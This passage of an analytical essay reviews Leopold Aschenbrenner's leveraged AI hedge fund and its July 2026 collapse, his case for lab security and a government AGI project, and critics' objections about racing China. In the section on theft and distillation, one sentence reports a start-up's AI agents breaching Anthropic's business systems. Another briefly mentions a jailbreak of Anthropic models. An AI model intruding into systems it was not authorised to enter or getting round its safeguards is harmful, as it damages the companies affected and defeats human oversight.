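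The fund followed much of this plan. Goldman reported in her profile of Aschenbrenner that it gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 and managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. Filings from February 2026 listed about $5.5 billion in American shares. Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, interpreted these holdings as a bet on electricity and computing capacity. The largest was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. The fund also owned shares in Bitcoin miners, whose sites already had the power connections that AI companies wanted.

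The fund managed $45 billion at its peak in July 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. A Financial Times report summarised in Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* says only that it managed more than $20 billion before the crisis.

The fund had borrowed heavily to buy AI shares, which then fell sharply. A German report, *Auf Pump* (2026), puts its leverage at about three to one. If that means three dollars of shares for every dollar of investors' money, a 22% fall in the shares was enough to wipe out two-thirds of that money. Lenders can demand more cash from such a fund as prices drop, which may force it to sell while prices are low. The fund sold most of its public shares at a discount to Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm, and used the money to repay lenders including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan.

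In a 30 July letter to investors, reported by Sen and Saini (2026), Aschenbrenner said the portfolio had lost 67% that month but was still up 80% for the year. He said other traders had moved against stocks publicly associated with the fund, and compared the effect to a bank run. He also said he had removed all leverage.

An investor with $100 in the fund at the start of 2026 would have had about $545 at the end of June and $180 at the end of July. Someone who invested $100 at the end of June would have had $33 at the end of July.

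The fund made a new $400 million bet within days, Stanciuc reported, and returned to public markets in September. Dina reports that it was up 88.5% for the year by the end of that month. Its largest disclosed purchase was a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian provider of AI computing. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October and another 11% in the first half of November. The filing only covers holdings on 30 September, but if the fund kept the whole stake, it lost about $275 million.

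### Conviction, or a reason to exaggerate

Aschenbrenner's friends see the fund as proof that he means what he says. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and former roommate, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was "literally putting" his money where his mouth is. A spokesperson said that almost all of Aschenbrenner's net worth was in the fund. Graham Duncan, who invests in the fund and advises it, said that it bought AI shares when they dropped after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

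His critics reply that the same stake gives him a reason to exaggerate. Dubach notes that a government AGI project would benefit power companies and defence contractors, and that a race to build trillion-dollar clusters would benefit the large cloud companies. Financial analysts normally have to disclose such interests, but the rules do not cover essays. Aschenbrenner, who was launching a fund, closes the chapter on clusters with an aside that comes close to recommending Nvidia and TSMC shares. He calls their prospects "still not even close to fully priced in".

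Some former colleagues object to the fund even if he is sincere. One former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that many people agree with his arguments but disapprove of raising money on AGI hype, "even if the hype is justified". A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use money and careers to do the most good, argued that a fund of this size supplies meaningful capital to the race he describes.

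Both readings can be true, because people who believe a forecast have good reason to invest in it and then benefit when others believe it too. His investment is evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is right. Even as evidence of sincerity, it is weaker than it looks. Dubach quotes Aschenbrenner repeating a friend's joke that the firm was a perfect hedge for him. If AGI came this decade, he would have turned his skills into capital before they lost their value, and if it did not, he would still be in his twenties.

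Aschenbrenner's conflict of interest matters most when readers cannot check his claims. Anyone can compare his power forecasts with orders for gas plants, but his predictions about progress inside Anthropic are much harder to test. His fund holds an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

The July collapse is weak evidence about whether the forecast is right. Investors feared that AI shares had become too expensive, which can be true even while AI improves and companies keep building. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion in combined revenue by that month. The fund could not wait for a recovery because its lenders wanted their money. An investor who had owned the same shares without borrowing would have lost perhaps a fifth of their value and could have kept them.

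The leverage is some evidence of how confident he was. Even if AI transforms the economy by 2030, as he forecast, chip shares could still fall 22% in any given month, and the fund's survival depended on their not doing so. He admitted in the July letter that the fund had come closer to permanent losses than was acceptable. By November, four months after the collapse, he was promising investors "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never" and talking to banks and brokers about borrowing again.

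## Lab security and the race with China

Aschenbrenner feared that the United States would build AGI first and then lose it to theft. In the essay he gets from that fear to The Project in four steps:

1. American labs cannot keep out the spies of a determined state.
2. Spies who take algorithmic secrets now, or model weights later, wipe out the American lead.
3. Without a lead, nobody will have time to make superintelligence safe.
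4. The United States must therefore secure the labs, keep the big clusters out of autocracies and begin The Project, because only a government can keep out another government.

Aschenbrenner set out the whole argument in the essay and in the interview with Patel. No post of his that does so has surfaced outside X.

### What spies could take

Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that the labs measure their security against "random tech startups". His best evidence is that Google DeepMind, which he thought probably had the best security of any lab, rated itself 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. On that scale, a lab needs level 3 to keep out North Korea and level 4 to have a chance against the most capable states. He also cites the arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google. Much of his other evidence is hearsay from San Francisco.

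Aschenbrenner thought model weights would matter only as models approached AGI, though protecting them would take years of preparation. He worried most about the theft of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. China could then run copies of it and start its own explosion, even if China had been far behind the day before.

Aschenbrenner argued that algorithmic secrets needed protection at once because the labs were already working on ways around the shortage of training text. In June 2024 he predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. He estimated that having the secrets was equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. If algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude (about threefold) a year, that is a lead of two to four years. He also estimated that American export controls on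 chips made computing power about three times as expensive for Chinese labs, so stealing one year's algorithmic progress would cancel the effect of the controls.

Some of his remedies are ordinary ones. Trading firms keep strategies secret even though an employee could explain them in an hour, and he thought only dozens of people at a lab needed to know the details of any one breakthrough. Stopping a state that made theft its top priority would take much more: data centres cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases, security clearances, research in secure rooms and constant test attacks by the National Security Agency. An unnamed security expert he cited estimated that China could probably still get the weights even after an all-out private effort to protect them, and that getting the odds below 10% would take something close to a government project.

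He also says the labs had not done more on security because a lab that accepted a 10% slowdown for it would fall behind its American rivals. If they all accepted the slowdown, the country would protect its secrets and still move at 90% of its pace.

### The memo and the dismissal

Aschenbrenner first made the argument inside OpenAI. He told Patel that he wrote a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" against theft by foreign actors, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He showed it to colleagues and a few leaders, most of whom called it helpful. After a major security incident some weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. OpenAI's leadership was unhappy about this, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning. He says the department also told him that worrying about Chinese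 espionage was racist and unconstructive, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*.

In April 2024 Woo and Palazzolo of The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said his supposed leak was a document on safety and security that he had shared with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He replied that the company had already published a similar timeline.

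He said OpenAI gave other reasons too. It accused him of being unforthcoming during its investigation and objected to his telling outsiders that AGI would probably become a government project. He had also declined to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding Sam Altman's return as chief executive. His most serious allegation is that OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning without the security memo.

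An OpenAI spokesperson said that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised internally and with the board were not the reason for his dismissal, NDTV reported. Mowshowitz thought the leak was a pretext if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete, but cautioned that it was only one side. The memo, the warning and the dismissal papers would help settle the matter, but none is public.

The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that in early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of its technology from a staff forum, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its AI. OpenAI told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the FBI, and did not think a foreign government was involved. Fortune (2024) reported that the breach prompted Aschenbrenner's memo to the board. The dates fit poorly, since staff learned of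 the breach a year before his dismissal and Transformer puts only "several months" between the warning and the dismissal. If it was the same incident, it supports his point that staff discussions can give away secrets, but it is not an example of Chinese espionage.

### Replies that favoured open publication

Mowshowitz was struck by how many people replied to a post about Chinese theft of AI secrets by proposing that the labs give the secrets away. He linked to the post without quoting it, and its text has not been found elsewhere. Ritwik Gupta, who praised the essay, argued that real innovation happens in the open and that the United States should keep its AI development open to stay competitive.

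In March 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote on X that he assumed China was downloading all American AI research every night. The essay quotes him as evidence of the labs' poor security. Elon Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's work. But Fortune (2024) explained that Andreessen was largely mocking OpenAI's turn to secrecy and did not want the government to intervene. If China already has the research, secrecy mainly keeps it from American universities and start-ups.

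That argument works only if the labs cannot keep secrets. Aschenbrenner thought they could, with effort. He also told Patel that China's good models were modified versions of open American ones. Mowshowitz granted that open publication speeds up development, but could not see how it would help the United States beat China, since China could copy everything.

The journalist Kelsey Piper found it outrageous to call concern about Chinese espionage racist, and equally outrageous to start an arms race because the other side might win one. Many of Aschenbrenner's critics similarly accepted his advice on security but not the conclusions he drew from it.

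### From a secure lead to The Project

In the essay, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years would let the United States slow down if its safety tests went badly. He thinks neither side could risk slowing down if the lead were only one or two months, because even a few months' advantage in superintelligence could decide a war.

For the same reason, he expects any treaty between equals to fail. In the interview, which Mowshowitz summarised in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he said a deal with China would be good but unstable, because either side could gain too much by breaking it. He would first make clear that the United States was going to win, then offer China respect and a share of the benefits. He wanted the clusters in America because a Gulf state could steal the weights or seize the chips, and would have leverage even if it did neither.

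He described The Project to Patel as a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government, and in the essay he compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Patel asked why anyone should trust a president with superintelligence, and why the country should not wait, since nationalisation is hard to undo. Aschenbrenner answered that the alternative was to hope for a benevolent dictator at a private company, while the government at least had courts, a Congress and a constitution. He said the government would not step in until the situation was clear, and admitted that he was not confident The Project would turn out well.

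Mowshowitz objected that whoever controls superintelligence is in effect the government, regardless of the constitution. Aschenbrenner's own premises support this objection. If, as he argues, a few months' lead is enough to defeat a nuclear power, it is hard to see how Congress could restrain a president with that lead.

### The case against racing

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought much of the essay's analysis was good but called racing China to AGI "one of the literally worst things someone could try to achieve". Rob Bensinger argued this most fully. He agreed that superintelligence could be 5 to 15 years away and that the labs should guard their secrets. But he thought that because nobody knows how to control such a system, whichever country wins the race will build one that kills everyone.

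Bensinger wanted an international alliance to ban AI smarter than humans until the science was far more advanced. As a first step, governments could limit frontier development to a few monitored clusters, with the same rules for every country. He noted that Aschenbrenner himself calls muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan".

Mowshowitz put odds on his disagreement, though he said he held them lightly. He was 95% sure that the labs could not keep out state spies. He put the chance that no good deal with China existed at only about 60%, rising to 80% after allowing for the need for both sides to agree and the risk that the United States would not recognise a good offer. He saw at least an even chance that a deal could hold in principle, because data centres are large and hard to hide. He put the odds of solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend,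 at about 40% with several extra years and perhaps 10% without them. By those estimates, a lead that bought the extra years would greatly improve the odds, but failure would still be more likely than success.

Aschenbrenner confirmed to Mowshowitz that he was not arguing for doing everything possible to win a race. As Mowshowitz understood it at the time, Aschenbrenner's position was that a close race between countries or labs would almost certainly end badly, as would a rival reaching superintelligence first. In this account, strong security and a single government-led effort are meant to prevent a close race and leave time for safety work and for negotiation from strength.

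This answers the charge that he wants a reckless sprint, but not Bensinger's objection that a year or two is far too little time. It also depends on how China reacts. Securing a lab threatens nobody, but China could see a huge American superintelligence project as a bid for permanent dominance and speed up its own work. Jeffrey Ladish, who replied to the essay, raised the possibility that nuclear powers would bomb a rival's data centres, and Aschenbrenner acknowledged in the interview that first strikes would be tempting.

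David Manheim replied to Aschenbrenner on X that the geopolitics was the least well supported part of the essay. He found it strange to imagine a government quick enough to nationalise the labs for military advantage but unable to see that it might lose control of what they built.

Another critic supported the worry that the essay is a self-fulfilling prophecy with securitisation theory, which is about how leaders justify extraordinary measures by presenting an issue as a matter of survival. In 2023 the political scientist Nathan Sears had compared ten threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change, and found that great powers tended to fail when they treated a threat as a contest between nations and did better when they treated it as a danger to everyone. The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity".

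The word counts are weak evidence, and Sears's cases do not establish what caused what. The United States and the Soviet Union may have failed to agree on atomic energy because they were already rivals, regardless of the language their leaders used. But the critic was right to take Aschenbrenner's influence seriously. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits him with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, and notes that a congressional commission on China had recommended one. It also states that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab.

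### Theft, distillation and China's progress

The period in which Aschenbrenner predicted key breakthroughs would leak ended in June 2026. In March 2026, Jamie Harris had Claude check the essay's main claims against current evidence, and another model, Gemini, criticised the results in two rounds. A commenter objected that the evaluation neglected the essay's central question, whether an arms race would develop, and Harris added a section on China.

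The commenter saw no arms race. The commenter said China had no frontier labs, only labs that copied other models, and was years away from making a capable chip of its own. Nor had it mounted a state cyberattack to steal weights or algorithmic secrets. A second commenter thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, even allowing for copying, which partly supported Aschenbrenner. But this commenter saw little sign of a Chinese push for AGI, since Chinese spending was small compared with America's and Beijing was discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to help Huawei. A third point was that evidence of espionage might not be public yet. Successful spies keep their thefts secret, so the lack of a known theft is only weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's view.

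In October 2026, eSecurity Planet reported that a start-up's AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that no model weights or source code had been exposed.

The best-documented form of Chinese copying is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It differs from the theft Aschenbrenner described because it requires access to the model but not to its weights or the lab's internal documents, so guards and an air gap around the training cluster would not prevent it. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*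 (September 2026). Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), quoted an American official who considered distillation the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Aschenbrenner had expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and open models to fall far behind. One commenter on Harris's evaluation put DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open models only three to six months behind the frontier. That estimate compares them with released models. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones, so the real lead is probably longer.

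A short lead could mean that secrets leaked, as he warned, or that they were worth less than he thought because Chinese researchers could work out the methods themselves. He told Patel that working them out would take years. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1, four months after o1 came out, and published its method. Nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek stole the method. Training models to reason by trial and error was among the advances Aschenbrenner had most wanted to keep from China when he wrote the essay.

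Distillation threatens Aschenbrenner's plan less than stolen weights would. A company that learns from a rival's answers has trouble overtaking that rival, and it has no new models to learn from if the rival stops releasing them. But a follower a few months behind still deprives the United States of the one- or two-year lead he wanted for safety.

### Government control in 2026

The US government has intervened, though not in the way Aschenbrenner proposed. In June 2026 an export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to Backlist, a digest of links and posts. The ban applied even inside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. According to posts in the digest, the dispute began over a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, which the administration wanted Anthropic to fix.

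The directive is the closest event so far to what he expected, because it treated access to a model as a national security matter. It also shows a harm that Kannegieter had warned of in Lawfare, where he wrote that belief in imminent AGI could justify excluding foreign researchers and so stifle work on safety. One researcher quoted in the digest said that only a minority of colleagues in the field were American citizens. The restriction kept the Fable line off the market only briefly, and a successor, Fable 5.2, was publicly available by November.

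The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is much weaker than The Project. Its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The companies remain separate and keep their own models and clusters. Stargate UAE, the planned campus in Abu Dhabi, also goes against Aschenbrenner's advice to keep the big clusters in the United States.

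Relations between the government and Anthropic have been especially poor. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Aschenbrenner expected The Project by 2027 or 2028, so his deadline has not passed, but he imagined the labs joining it as willing contractors.
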